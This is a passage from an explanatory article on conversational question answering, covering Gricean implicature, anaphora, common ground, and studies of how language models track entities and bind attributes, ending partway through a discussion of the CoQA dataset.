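# Implicature, Reference and Entity Tracking in Conversational Question Answering

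## What a listener must work out in a conversation

In conversational question answering, a system answers questions whose meaning or evidence depends on earlier turns of a conversation. The system is usually a large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text to predict how text continues. People in conversation use pronouns, drop words and answer indirectly, relying on the listener to work out what they leave unsaid. Researchers build question-answering tests on dialogue to see whether language models can work this out too. Much of what these tests measure belongs to pragmatics, the part of meaning that goes beyond the literal words and depends on who says something, to whom and in what context.

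This invented exchange illustrates nearly everything a listener must work out in a conversation. Ana asks Ben, "Did Leo take the keys?" Ben says, "He was at the office all day." Ana then asks, "And the wallet?", and Ben replies, "Some of the cards are still in it." Most people would follow this easily, even though Ben never says yes or no, Ana's question about the wallet has no verb, and nobody states whether Leo took anything.

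### The exchange, turn by turn

Ana's opening question brings Leo and a set of keys into the conversation. Karttunen's 1969 conference paper *Discourse Referents* approached this step by imagining a machine that reads a text and stores its content to answer questions about it. The machine would need a record for every person, object or event in the text, and it would have to detect when a new one appears. Karttunen used the term "discourse referent" for anything that a later pronoun or definite phrase can refer back to. Fraurud (1990) mentions "discourse entity" as another name for this. Entity tracking means keeping these records current, including where things are and what has happened to them.

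Some nouns don't introduce anything that later sentences can refer to. After "Bill has a car" a speaker can continue "It is black", but after "Bill doesn't have a car" the same continuation makes no sense, because there is no car to talk about. The same contrast appears with "a unicorn" in place of "a car", so it depends on the discourse and not on what exists in the world. The verb also matters. After "John managed to find an apartment", later sentences can describe the apartment, but after "John failed to find an answer" there is no answer to describe. Karttunen's general rule is that an indefinite phrase ("a car", "an apartment") sets up a lasting entity when the speaker asserts, implies or presupposes the truth of the clause it belongs to, provided no word like "every" governs it. Yes-no questions don't meet that condition. If Ana had asked "Did Leo take a key?", Ben could not have continued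 "It is on the shelf". But she said "the keys", and a definite phrase presupposes that the thing exists, so Ben looks for keys he already knows about.

The next sentence is "He was at the office all day." The word "he" is an example of anaphora, the use of an expression that gets its reference from something mentioned earlier. Hirst's *Anaphora* describes it as an abbreviated reference that the speaker expects the listener to be able to expand. The earlier expression is called the antecedent, and finding it is called resolution. Coreference is the relation between two expressions that refer to the same entity, as "he" and "Leo" do here. The resolution is easy because Leo is the only man in the conversation whom Ben would call "he".

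"And the wallet?" is an ellipsis because Ana omits words that Ben can restore from context. Hirst treats ellipsis as an extreme case of anaphora, with nothing in the place where a pronoun might stand. The full question is "Did Leo take the wallet?", and its missing words come from Ana's earlier question. A listener who took them from Ben's answer, the sentence just before, would get "Was the wallet at the office all day?", which is a sensible question but almost certainly the wrong one.

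In Ben's last line, "it" is the wallet. Grammar excludes the keys (plural) and Leo (a person), but not the office. To rule that out, a listener needs the everyday knowledge that people keep cards in wallets. The same knowledge explains why Ben can say "the cards" when nobody has mentioned any. Hirst has a similar example from a novel, in which a truck drives up to a house and a character remarks that "he" is a careful driver, because the truck is enough to bring a driver to mind.

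### What Ben says and what he implies

Ana learns more from Ben than his sentences literally mean. The standard account of how this works comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who presented it in lectures at Harvard in 1967. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) separates what a speaker says from what the speaker implicates. He coined the noun "implicature" for something a speaker conveys without saying it, which the listener infers from what was said and the context.

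What a speaker says depends on more than the dictionary meanings of the words. Grice's example is "He is in the grip of a vice". Someone who knows English but not the circumstances can tell only that some male person or animal either has a bad habit he cannot shake or has a body part stuck in a tool. To know what the speaker said, one also needs to know who "he" is, when the speaker said it, and which sense of "vice" applies. So the link from "he" to Leo is part of what Ben says, whereas Ben only implicates that Leo did not take the keys.

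Ben can mislead Ana without saying anything false. His words would be false if Leo had spent the day at the beach, but they would be true, though misleading, if Leo was at the office from morning to night with the keys in his pocket. Allott draws the same distinction in *Conversational Implicature*, an encyclopedia article, using the example of a woman who refuses cake by saying that she is on a diet. Allott also points out that listeners have to infer part of what a speaker says, as well as what the speaker implies. Nothing in the word "he" identifies Leo, so a listener has to infer that Ben means him. The two inferences also depend on each other. Grice lists the identity of the references among the things a hearer needs to work out an implicature, and if Ana took "he" to be Leo's brother, she would learn nothing about Leo and the keys from Ben's answer.

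When Ben says "some of the cards are still in it," Ana will also conclude that some are gone, even though his remark would be literally true if all of them were still there. This is a scalar implicature, the inference that a stronger statement ("all") is false because the speaker chose a weaker one ("some").

What entitles her to such conclusions, on Grice's account, is that conversation is normally a cooperative business. His cooperative principle tells speakers to make each contribution fit the accepted purpose of the exchange at the point where it comes. Under it he placed four groups of maxims, and he illustrated each with people working together on something other than talk:

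- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange needs, and no more. A mechanic who needs four screws expects a helper to pass four, not two or six.
- Quality: try to say what is true, which means not saying what you believe false or lack evidence for. A cook who needs sugar does not expect salt.
- Relation: be relevant. Someone mixing a cake has no use for a good book at that moment.
- Manner: be clear, which includes being brief and orderly and avoiding obscurity and ambiguity. A helper should make plain what he is contributing and get on with it.

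By these maxims, Ben's line about the office seems irrelevant until Ana supposes that he means "no", and his "some" seems to say too little unless "all" would have been false. But speakers may also say too little because they don't know more. In Grice's example, two people are planning a trip to France. One asks where a friend lives, and the other replies "Somewhere in the South of France". The reply is too vague to be useful, probably because the speaker does not know the town and will not make one up. The speaker breaks the maxim of quantity to avoid breaking the maxim of quality. Ben too may have said "some" because he glimpsed a few cards and did not count them, in which case Ana should conclude only that he cannot vouch for the rest.

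Grice himself admitted that the maxim "be relevant" leaves open hard questions about what relevance is. Allott's main complaint is that the maxims can help a hearer recognise that the speaker is implying something without helping the hearer work out what it is. Some theorists also doubt that cooperation is needed at all. In an example that Allott takes from the linguist Stephen Levinson, counsel asks a defendant under cross-examination whether something happened on many occasions, and the defendant answers "Not many". Among friends, that would imply that it happened at least sometimes. Counsel cannot count on the defendant to cooperate, and so has to ask "Some?" and get a yes. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson dropped the maxims and built their relevance theory on a single principle about what makes an utterance worth a hearer's attention. These disagreements matter less for testing, because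 theorists widely agree that the listener looks for the best explanation of why the speaker chose those words in that situation.

### How implicatures behave

This kind of reasoning makes conversational implicatures calculable, meaning that a listener could in principle defend the conclusion with an argument, even if in practice they grasp it immediately. Grice made this a requirement. He used the term conventional implicature for a suggestion that comes from the fixed meaning of a word, with no argument behind it.

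Speakers can also cancel an implicature, which means withdrawing or weakening it without contradicting anything literally said. Ben could have told Ana, "He was at the office all day, but he took them with him this morning", and she would have found the answer roundabout but consistent. By contrast, "He was at the office all day, but he wasn't at the office" is a contradiction. "Some of the cards are still in it, in fact all of them" is also consistent, because "in fact all of them" cancels only an implicature. Context alone can cancel an implicature too. If Ana and Ben both know that the keys were lying on a desk at the office, Ben's same sentence no longer suggests "no", and if anything it suggests that Leo had a chance to take them.

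Grice called an implicature particularized if, like this one, it depends on the situation. A generalized implicature is one that a form of words carries unless something blocks it, and many linguists count the inference from "some" to "not all" as generalized. Others, including Sperber and Wilson, think the two kinds differ only in degree. Cancellation is an imperfect test for implicature, because listeners can revise other inferences too. If Ben added "my brother, I mean", Ana would drop her inference that "he" was Leo, which was not an implicature.

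Rewording does not usually remove an implicature. "He didn't leave work until evening" would have conveyed the same "no". (Implicatures that depend on an odd choice of words are the exception.)

Finally, implicatures often stay partly indeterminate. In Grice's example, a man says of a friend who works in a bank that he "hasn't been to prison yet". The speaker may be suggesting that the friend is easily tempted, or that his colleagues are treacherous. When several explanations would fit, he implicates only that one of them is true. Ben's last line similarly implies fairly clearly that the wallet is still around, so Leo did not take it, but the listener cannot tell whether Ben is also hinting that someone took the missing cards, or who.

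### What both sides take for granted

Ana can infer "no" from Ben's first reply only if they both assume that the keys were not in the office. Neither of them states this assumption, but it is part of their common ground, the information that the participants in a conversation take each other to accept.

*Common Ground* (Stalnaker, 2002) gives a formal definition. Aφ means that everyone in the group accepts φ for the purposes of the conversation, and Bφ means that everyone in the group believes φ. φ is common ground when Aφ, BAφ, BBAφ and so on without end are all true. Stalnaker chose acceptance over belief because people often let a falsehood pass. If Alice refers to "the man drinking a martini" and Bob knows that the glass holds mineral water, he may say nothing, since he can see whom she means, and accept for the rest of the conversation that the man is drinking a martini.

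It is hard for a person to keep an endless series of beliefs about beliefs in mind. According to the entry on common ground in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS), each level multiplies the number of propositions by the number of people, so four levels require 30 propositions for two people (2 + 4 + 8 + 16) and more than 11,000 for ten. An alternative that goes back to the philosopher David Lewis requires only a shared basis, such as an agreement both parties remember making, which shows each of them that the other has the same information.

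The psychologist Herbert Clark sorted common ground by its source. Personal common ground comes from experiences that particular people have shared, including the conversation so far. Communal common ground is what people can assume of each other as members of the same community, such as dentists or English speakers. Ana and Ben need personal common ground to know which office Ben means, while they know that wallets hold cards from communal common ground.

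Participants can also be wrong about what they share. In one of Stalnaker's examples, Alice gestures towards a group of women and says that "she" is the senior senator from California, but Bob cannot tell which woman she means. He knows that Alice is taking something for granted, but he cannot work out what it is by himself. In a real conversation, he could ask. Clark and his colleagues use the term "grounding" for the back-and-forth by which people establish that they have understood each other. The OECS entry illustrates it with a recorded exchange in which Roger asks Nina whether she and her husband have a car, stumbling over the word. Nina checks by asking, "Have a car?" She answers no only after Roger says yeah.

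*LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (2025), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, points out that overhearers, unlike participants, cannot ground meaning with the speakers. A model that reads a finished transcript is in the same position. It cannot ask Ben which office he means or where the keys were, so it must rely on what is usual, such as people keeping their keys at home.

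### From comprehension to a score

None of this inference is visible from outside. A researcher could ask a system to mark every pair of coreferring expressions, but that tests a linguist's notation along with comprehension, and it does not extend easily to implicatures. Questions are simpler. People and machines can both answer them, and a wrong resolution usually leads to a wrong answer that someone can check. Each step in the conversation between Ana and Ben has a question that exposes a mistake:

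| What the listener supplies | Question | Right answer | Answer after a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He" is Leo | Who was at the office all day? | Leo | Ben |
| The answer about the keys implies "no" | Does Ben think Leo took the keys? | No | Yes |
| "And the wallet?" is short for a full question | What does Ana want to know about the wallet? | Whether Leo took it | Whether it was at the office |
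| "It" is the wallet | Where are the remaining cards? | In the wallet | At the office |
| "Some" suggests "not all" | Are any cards missing? | Yes | No |

"Usually" is a necessary word here, because a guess or a shortcut can also land on the right answer.

A dataset is a large collection of such items. Each item has a dialogue or other text, a question, sometimes a set of options, and an entry in the answer key, which lists the answers the designers count as correct. Accuracy is the share of items on which the system's answer matches the key. A system that gets 130 of 200 yes-no items right has an accuracy of 65%.

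That figure means little without the chance level, the score expected from guessing. With k equally likely options, the chance level is 1/k, which is 50% for yes-no items and 25% for items with four options. The score to beat is higher when one answer is correct more often than the others. If "no" is correct on 130 of the 200 items, a program that always answers "no" also scores 65%. Over 200 yes-no items, the score from random guessing has a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points, so 54% is hard to tell from guessing. Questions with free-form answers bring the chance level close to zero, but scoring them requires a rule for deciding whether "Leo's wallet" matches "the wallet".

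The human baseline, the score people get on the same items, is at the other end of the scale. If people average 90% on the yes-no test and guessing gets 50%, a model that scores 65% has covered 15 of the 40 points between guessing and the human average. The baseline depends on which people are tested. Allott cites a 2001 study by Ira Noveck in which young children, a few of them as old as nine, treated "some" as compatible with "all" where adults did not, so eight-year-olds might well say that no cards need be missing from the wallet.

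For implied meanings, the human baseline also serves as a check on the answer key. A listener can tell whether Leo was at the office from what Ben said, but has to judge what Ben was hinting at about the missing cards. If a third of adults read the hint differently from the designers, it makes more sense to drop the item or record the split than to mark those adults wrong.

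## Tracking entities when every fact is stated

Readers rarely disagree about the right answer when a text states every fact. If a story says that Mary took the apple to the kitchen and nobody touched it afterwards, the apple is in the kitchen. Researchers therefore test entity tracking by itself with texts like this, which don't have the hints and missing words that Ana and Ben relied on.

The task is a chain of updates. A state lists the entities and their current properties, such as where each one is. Every sentence turns the old state into a new one:

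sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, uₜ)

Here uₜ is the sentence at step t, sₜ₋₁ is the state before it and sₜ the state after it. A question at the end reads something off the final state. A short invented story shows the steps:

| Sentence | Mary | John | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| (at the start) | garden | hallway | garden |
| Mary took the apple to the kitchen. | kitchen | hallway | kitchen |
| John went to the kitchen. | kitchen | kitchen | kitchen |
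| John picked up the apple. | kitchen | kitchen | kitchen, in John's hands |
| John went to the office. | kitchen | office | office, in John's hands |

The answer to "Where is the apple?" is "in the office", although no sentence mentions the apple and the office together. The last sentence changes the apple's location only because John was already holding it. A program that looked for the last place mentioned with the apple would answer "kitchen".

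### Simulated stories and false beliefs

*Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) introduces twenty question-answering tests, known as bAbI, and presents them as prerequisites for any system meant to converse with people. The tests are generated by a simulation, like an old text adventure game, in which characters walk between rooms and pick up, drop and hand over objects. A simple grammar turns commands such as "joe get football" into sentences. Because the simulation records where everything is, it also supplies the right answers.

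Each test isolates one skill. In one, the answer is a location stated in a single sentence. Another requires combining two sentences, as when "John is in the playground" and "John picked up the football" together imply that the football is in the playground. A third tests coreference ("Daniel was in the kitchen. Then he went to the studio."), though the pronoun refers to the nearest candidate.

Systems had 1,000 training questions per test and needed 95% accuracy to pass, a threshold that Weston and colleagues called arbitrary. A classifier that matched words and short phrases averaged 34%, and a standard recurrent network of the time averaged 49%. Neither could chain facts, and they scored 2% and 20% on questions whose answers depended on two sentences. The best system was an extended memory network, which stores each sentence separately and searches them for the relevant ones. It averaged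 93% and passed 16 of the 20 tests, failing at counting, listing, spatial reasoning and finding a path between rooms. It had extra help because its training data marked the sentences that supported each answer.

Within a few years, newer networks failed only one or two of the twenty tests. Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering*, considered the tests too easy and objected that one correct answer does not show that a system has the whole state right. To address this, they borrowed a method from child psychology. In the Sally-Anne experiment, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, Anne moves it to her own box, and the experimenter asks a child where Sally will look for it. The experimenter also asks where the marble really is and where it was at the beginning, to guard against lucky guesses.

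In the version for machines, Anne moves some milk from the fridge to the pantry. Sally watches, is out of the room, or comes back after Anne has left and sees the milk in its new place. In the last case, Anne is wrong about what Sally believes.

| Question | Sally watches | Sally is away | Sally returns after Anne leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where was the milk at the beginning? | fridge | fridge | fridge |
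| Where is the milk really? | pantry | pantry | pantry |
| Where will Sally look for the milk? | pantry | fridge | pantry |
| Where does Anne think that Sally searches for the milk? | pantry | fridge | fridge |

To answer all four questions, the system now needs the current state, the earlier state, and a separate state for what each character believes. Nematzadeh and colleagues tested four networks with added memory. All four reached 100% when each story contained one scenario. When a story contained several scenarios in a row, their averages ranged from 82% to 94%, and none got above 95% on every kind of question.

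Surprisingly, all four networks fell short in every type of story on the question about where the milk was at the beginning, which requires no insight into anyone's mind. The network with the best average answered it correctly only 39.7% of the time in the stories where Sally watches, though it did well on where the milk really was. Irrelevant sentences at random places also hurt that network's accuracy the most, cutting its average from 94% to 77%.

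### Boxes and their contents

Those networks had learned from thousands of examples of the test itself. Large language models learn from general text, and it was unclear whether that teaches them to track anything. A 2021 study by Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas suggested that it does. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a fact from the numbers inside a network. The texts described seven beakers of coloured liquid and gave instructions to pour, mix or drain them, and the probe correctly identified about 75% of the beakers' states.

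Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, broke that figure down. In 62.7% of cases, the beaker had not changed since the start. In another 24.9%, it was empty at the end, which a single instruction such as "Drain the fourth beaker" reveals. In the remaining 12.4%, where tracking was necessary, the probe was right 3.1% of the time.

Kim and Schuster designed their own test to close these loopholes. A text lists the contents of seven boxes and then gives up to twelve instructions to put an object into a box, remove one, or move one between boxes. The model completes a sentence such as "Box 2 contains ...". The objects are random (a book, a rock, a brain), so the model gains no advantage from having read that eggs usually end up in bowls. No instruction empties a box outright. An answer is correct only if it names every object in the box and no others. Any given box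 is unaffected by most instructions, so Kim and Schuster reported accuracy by the number of instructions that had affected the box being asked about.

In Kim and Schuster's main comparison, only GPT-3.5 consistently beat a baseline that guessed among objects mentioned alongside the box, and it still named the exact contents in more than 25% of cases after seven operations. GPT-3 and Flan-T5, a smaller model trained to follow instructions, mostly repeated the initial contents. Kim and Schuster also compared several versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and found that those trained on program code did better, including one that had no training on human feedback. They speculated that code teaches tracking because a programmer must keep track of what each variable holds. A follow-up, *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024), extended the comparison to openly available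 models. T5, a small model, could also learn the task from examples. After training on the boxes, it was nearly perfect on new scenarios in the same wording, but much worse when the wording changed.

In two harder versions of the task, a reader had to know what the boxes currently held to work out what an instruction referred to. In one, an instruction could be "Move the contents of Box 1 to Box 2", which names no objects. In the other, boxes could hold a big brain and a small brain, and the text said just "the brain" whenever the box contained only one brain. GPT-3.5 still beat the baseline, but its advantage shrank quickly as operations accumulated.

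Kim and Schuster did not measure a human baseline. They acknowledged that most people could not remember the changing contents of seven boxes, but they had no trouble themselves as long as they could reread the text.

### Short stories with a human baseline

In August 2026, Drożdż and Heilbron published such a baseline, together with a test that looks more like ordinary reading, in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*. They argued that the box test is closer to running a program than to understanding a story. Their texts describe someone tidying a room. In a typical one, Sophia puts a key into a basket, where she notices a photo. She moves the key to a box and the photo to a bag, then glances out of the window. The task is to say where the key is.

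The stories have five levels of complexity, from one object in one place to four objects across four places. Harder stories are also longer, so Drożdż and Heilbron varied which object they asked about. If people simply forget what they read longest ago, they should do worse on objects from early in the story.

The researchers asked where the key was in two ways. The explicit task required a one-word answer to a prompt like "The key is in the ...". In the implicit task, people chose between two continuations, one in which Sophia later picks up the key from the right place and one in which she picks it up from a wrong place. For models, the researchers compared the probabilities assigned to the two continuations, which allowed them to test small models that cannot follow instructions or answer questions.

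The 48 human participants were native English speakers. They had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to respond. Excluding anyone who scored below 50% on a task left 41 people for the explicit task and 43 for the implicit one. Accuracy on the explicit task averaged 75.3%, falling from 87.2% at the simplest level to 65.0% at the fourth. On the implicit task it averaged 79.3%, falling from 89.0% to 76.0%. People did not see the fifth level, because the fourth had already proved demanding in a pilot. Each added level cut the odds of a correct answer by about 32%. How recently the object had appeared made no significant difference, so the number of things to follow, rather than the length of the story, apparently limited people's accuracy.

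The models came mainly from two fully open families, Pythia and OLMo 2. Pythia has eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and OLMo 2 ranges from 1 billion to 32 billion. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, two 2024 models with about 70 billion parameters each, served as strong reference points.

On the implicit task, Pythia's accuracy rose steadily with size, from 53.5% for the smallest model, barely better than guessing, to 89.6% for the largest. It reached human accuracy at 410 million parameters. The smallest OLMo 2 model scored 88.5%. Small models, like people, did worse on more complex stories, but the two 70-billion-parameter models stayed close to 100% at every level of complexity on both tasks. OLMo 2's 32-billion-parameter model scored lower on the implicit task than the smaller 13-billion one, which the researchers attribute to changes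 in how its developers trained it.

The smaller models did worse on the explicit task than on the implicit one. Pythia and the basic versions of OLMo 2 performed at or below chance on the explicit task. Versions of OLMo 2 trained further to follow instructions did better, scoring 55.3% at 1 billion parameters, 65.6% at 13 billion and 93.5% at 32 billion, so only the largest clearly exceeded the human average. The same training did not help on the implicit task, and it lowered the 1-billion-parameter model's score to 78.0%. Drożdż and Heilbron conclude that instruction training helps a model express what it has tracked without making it better at tracking.

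A model might also score well by associating rings and wallets with drawers. To rule this out, the researchers swapped the objects for pronounceable nonsense words ("gallel" for "wallet") or for things nobody could put in a drawer, such as a volcano, a cathedral or happiness. The models assigned the nonsense stories probabilities at least 10¹⁷ times lower than the normal ones, but accuracy changed by no more than three percentage points. This is good evidence that the models were not relying on such associations.

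The claim about models under a billion parameters rests on the implicit task, but some of that task's items can be answered without tracking the object. In at least three of the paper's example items, the wrong continuation takes the object from a container that the story never mentioned, so a model could get them right just by assigning higher probability to words already in the story. In other examples the wrong container is the object's previous location, which is a fairer test. The paper does not report accuracy separately for the two kinds of item, so it is hard to tell how much this flaw helps a model like the 410-million-parameter one.

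The test conditions also affect the comparison with people. People read under time pressure and saw the question afterwards, whereas a model can use every word of the story while answering. Untimed readers who could look back at the story would surely do better than 75%. But excluding low scorers raised the human average and made it harder for models to beat.

### How models keep entities apart

These scores don't show how a model arrives at an answer. To track entities, a model must at least keep the contents of Box 2 separate from those of Box 3. Researchers call the link between an entity and its attribute a binding, and they have studied it most closely in texts where nothing changes.

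The models in these studies are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. The activations pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. In these models information never flows the other way, so what the model computes for an early sentence cannot depend on a later question.

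Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used short texts that link each person to a country: Alice's home is the capital of France, for example, and Bob's is the capital of Thailand. They proposed that the model attaches a matching tag, or binding ID, to each pair. If k is the number of the pair, the activation for an entity e is roughly a sum:

Γ(e, k) = f(e) + b(k)

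The term f(e) encodes the identity ("Alice") and b(k) encodes the tag. Attributes have an equivalent formula. To answer a question about Alice, the model searches for the attribute whose tag matches hers.

Researchers can test this by editing activations while the model runs. When they swapped only the tags on France and Thailand, the model placed Alice in Bangkok, as predicted. Accuracy on the original answers fell from 99% to 0% for the first person and from 100% to 3% for the second. Swapping the tags on the people as well restored accuracy to 97% and 99%, because the pairs matched again. Random changes had almost no effect.

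Feng and Steinhardt also found that shifting the words' positions hardly mattered. But a tag can depend on the order in which pairs appear. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) located a component of the activations that encodes this order and affects which attribute the model retrieves.

Order is an unreliable guide in longer lists. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on up to twenty groups of entities in a row. The models relied on position for the first and last groups. For groups in the middle, the positional signal blurred into neighbouring groups and accounted for only about 20% of one model's behaviour. The models compensated with two other methods. Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and the question "Who loves pie?", a model can find the clause that contains "pie", or it can follow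 a pointer directly to the word "Ann". A formula combining all three methods had 95% agreement with the models' predictions.

### What happens when the state changes

Binding explains how a model could answer questions about the boxes before anyone touches them. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (May 2026), Tang, Zhao and colleagues examined what happens once the instructions begin. They tested Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters), CodeLlama (13 billion) and Llama 3.1 (70 billion) on a slightly reworded version of the box task.

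At the end of the text, the model had information about the box in the question but little about the others. Tang and colleagues trained probes on the activations at the last token, the word "the" in "Box 1 contains the". Probes for whether an object was in the queried box scored close to 90%, where guessing gives about 50%. Probes for the location of every object scored below 30% on objects that the text had mentioned, where guessing gives about 12%. The obvious method, updating a record of all the boxes sentence by sentence as in the table about Mary and John, should have left the location of every object in these activations.

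The researchers conclude that the model gathers the relevant pieces from the whole text in parallel, once the question makes clear which box matters. Probes on the box numbers within each instruction could not reliably recover what that box contained at that point, which suggests that the model did not keep a running record for each box and fetch the relevant one at the end. Nor did it seem to work through the history at the last token. That would make older states readable in earlier layers and newer ones in later layers, but the older and final states became readable at about the same depth.

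A failed probe does not prove that information is missing, since the model may store it in a form that a simple classifier cannot read. In a June 2026 study, *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg provided a different kind of support by editing activations as well as reading them. They tested four models on texts in which, for example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, and then the items in R and S change places. The models kept the original pairs after the swap instead of rewriting the contents. When the question asked about Box R, they redirected it from R's tag to S's tag and retrieved the sock from the sentence that first mentioned it. In one Gemma model, 38 of its 672 attention heads were enough to reach 89% accuracy, compared with 34% for random sets of the same size.

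Tang and colleagues had suspected that models avoid step-by-step updating because the instructions in the box task name the objects. The swap instruction names no objects, and the models still did not update until the question. However, Oh and Demberg's texts contained only one or two swaps. In 2025, Belinda Li, Zifan Carl Guo and Jacob Andreas found that transformers trained specifically on long series of rearrangements can learn to combine the changes layer by layer. Ordinary language models apparently don't combine changes this way on the box task.

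**PUT.** When an instruction puts a watch into Box 1, the model forms a new binding in much the same way as for the initial contents. Tang and colleagues traced this process through four groups of attention heads. The first group records the watch's position in the order of objects at the "1" in the instruction. The second retrieves this position at the "1" in the question. The third passes it to the last token, and the fourth uses it to find the word "watch" and raise its score as the next word. The heads that handle PUT partly differ from those that handle the initial description, but they do similar jobs. When a box held both an original object and an added one, the first word of CodeLlama's answer was correct 91% of the time, but it named the full contents in only about 19% of cases.

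Removal is harder to study because the right answer leaves a word out. Tang and colleagues compared each object's score with and without a REMOVE instruction in the text. The instruction raised the scores of most objects in the text, but it raised the removed object's score much less, so that object dropped in the ranking. The effect was weaker when the object had been removed from a box that the question did not ask about.

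The cause appears to be a tag on the object's name that marks it as removed. Probes could detect the removal at both the object's name and the box number, but only the copy at the name affected the answer. When the researchers erased that copy, the removed object came back. Erasing the copy at the box number did nothing. The tag therefore marks the hat as gone from every box, not just Box 0. This does no harm in the original test, because no two objects share a name and an object removed from one box cannot be in another. A similar drop in ranking appeared in some models without code training, including Mistral 7B.

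**MOVE.** When an object is moved, the model combines the two operations by tagging the object as removed and binding it to the new box. For the model to answer correctly about the new box, the new binding presumably has to outweigh the suppression from the removal tag.

### Failures the tag predicts

If removal works this way, it should go wrong on some texts, even if the original test contains none of them. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 examples of each of three kinds of such texts. They counted how often the model wrongly left out the object, and then how often erasing the tag in a single layer made the model include it again.

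| Text and question | Left out by CodeLlama 13B | Left out by Llama 3.1 70B | Repaired (13B / 70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% | 66% / 59% |
| There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% | 73% / 74% |
| Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% | 24% / 50% |

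The example with two pills is the most convincing. The instruction is clear, and a reader who kept a record of each box would not lose the second pill. The hat example is more debatable because "Remove the hat from Box 0" presupposes a hat in Box 0, and a cooperative person might decide that the speaker got the number wrong and take the hat out of Box 3. These items have no human baseline, so it is unclear how many people would do that.

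The larger model made only a handful of errors in the case where the peach returns, and its 50% repair rate is calculated from those. For the smaller model, erasing the tag helped less in this case than in the others. Tang and colleagues think this is because the model also has to identify which instruction came last, and the tag carries no information about that.

The repair confirms the diagnosis, but it would not work as a general fix because erasing the tag also brings back objects that really were removed in the text. Someone would have to know in advance which removals to undo.

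### Whether the two 2026 results conflict

Models outperform people at following objects through a story, according to one account, but according to another they can lose track of a pill because someone took a different pill out of another box. These accounts can both be true, since a fragile method can score very well on a test that doesn't cover its weak points.

The tidying stories do seem to avoid them. In all the example stories that Drożdż and Heilbron print for the explicit task, the right answer is the container most recently named as the object's location. A model can therefore find it by gathering what the text says about the object once the question arrives, without updating anything earlier. The answer is also an object's location, whereas in the box task it is a box's contents, so a tag that makes a model less likely to output "key" has little effect when the answer is "drawer".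 No two objects in the examples have the same name.

The method is harder to apply to the box task. Given two worked examples, Llama 3.1 70B was right 91% of the time after one change to the queried box and 57% after seven. Llama 3.3, a later model of the same size and family, was almost perfect on the stories. Drożdż and Heilbron note that they cannot tell from their scores which method produced them, and *WMIP* (2026) makes the same point about a test in which models apply a series of additions and subtractions to three named quantities. Accuracy also fell in that test as the updates accumulated. A more direct check would be to give both people and models stories with duplicate objects and removals, which neither of the two studies did.

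Newer models can write out intermediate steps before answering, which should help. Tang and colleagues suggest that this breaks a long history into shorter stretches, so the signals have less time to fade. But it does not remove the limit. *When Context Changes* (2026) gave frontier reasoning models the starting state, the rules and all 2,048 operations of an invented work log, in which some operations counted and others were trial runs or had been aborted. The models failed to work out the current state from the full history, but the task was much easier when the prompt supplied that state directly.

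Another approach keeps the state outside the model. In *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026), a language model translates each line of text into a formal update, and an ordinary program applies the update to a stored record. This is the equation from the start of the section, with the function f written by hand. The approach depends on each line making its update clear, but lines in a conversation often don't.

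## Finding what a follow-up question refers to

The question "Where?" is unclear by itself but can be clear in the middle of a conversation, because earlier turns supply the missing content. In the same way, Ana's "And the wallet?" took its verb from her question about the keys. *CoQA* (Reddy, Chen and Manning, 2018) gives an example conversation in which most of the questions depend on earlier turns. Two people are discussing a news article about the 2013 race for governor of Virginia. According to the article, the Democrat, Terry McAuliffe, hasn't trailed in a poll since May, and the Republican, Ken Cuccinelli, will need a miracle to avoid conceding defeat in Richmond on Tuesday evening.

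| Question | Meaning in context | Right answer | A wrong link | Answer it produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What are the candidates running for? | (clear from the article) | Governor | | |
| Where? | Where are they running for governor? | Virginia | The question is about the concession speech | Richmond |
| Who is the democratic candidate? | (clear from the article) | Terry McAuliffe | | |
| Who is his opponent? | Who is McAuliffe's opponent? | Ken Cuccinelli | "His" is Cuccinelli | Terry McAuliffe |
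| What party does he belong to? | What party does Cuccinelli belong to? | Republican | "He" is still McAuliffe | Democratic |
| Which of them is winning? | Which of the two candidates is winning? | Terry McAuliffe | Only Cuccinelli, the last person named, is in focus | Ken Cuccinelli |

All the wrong answers are plausible because each is a person, place or party from the article. A rule that a pronoun refers to the person in the last answer would work for "his" and "he". It fails for "them", which needs names from two answers, and doesn't help with "Where?", whose missing words come from the previous question.

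In a real conversation, one wrong link can also cause another. A system that named McAuliffe as the opponent would probably take "he" in the next question to be McAuliffe too. The standard tests supply the correct answers to all earlier questions, so their scores do not include these follow-on mistakes.

### Questioners who can and cannot see the text

The conversation comes from a dataset, also called CoQA, with 127,000 questions from about 8,000 conversations. Reddy and colleagues paired up crowdworkers and showed both the same passage, typically a few paragraphs long. One worker asked questions, and the other highlighted the relevant text and edited it into a natural answer. If the questioner typed a word from the passage, the software suggested a paraphrase. The researchers chose passages with several characters or events, because a passage about one person leads to questions that are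 all about that person. The average question has 5.5 words, compared with 10.1 in SQuAD, a dataset of standalone questions.

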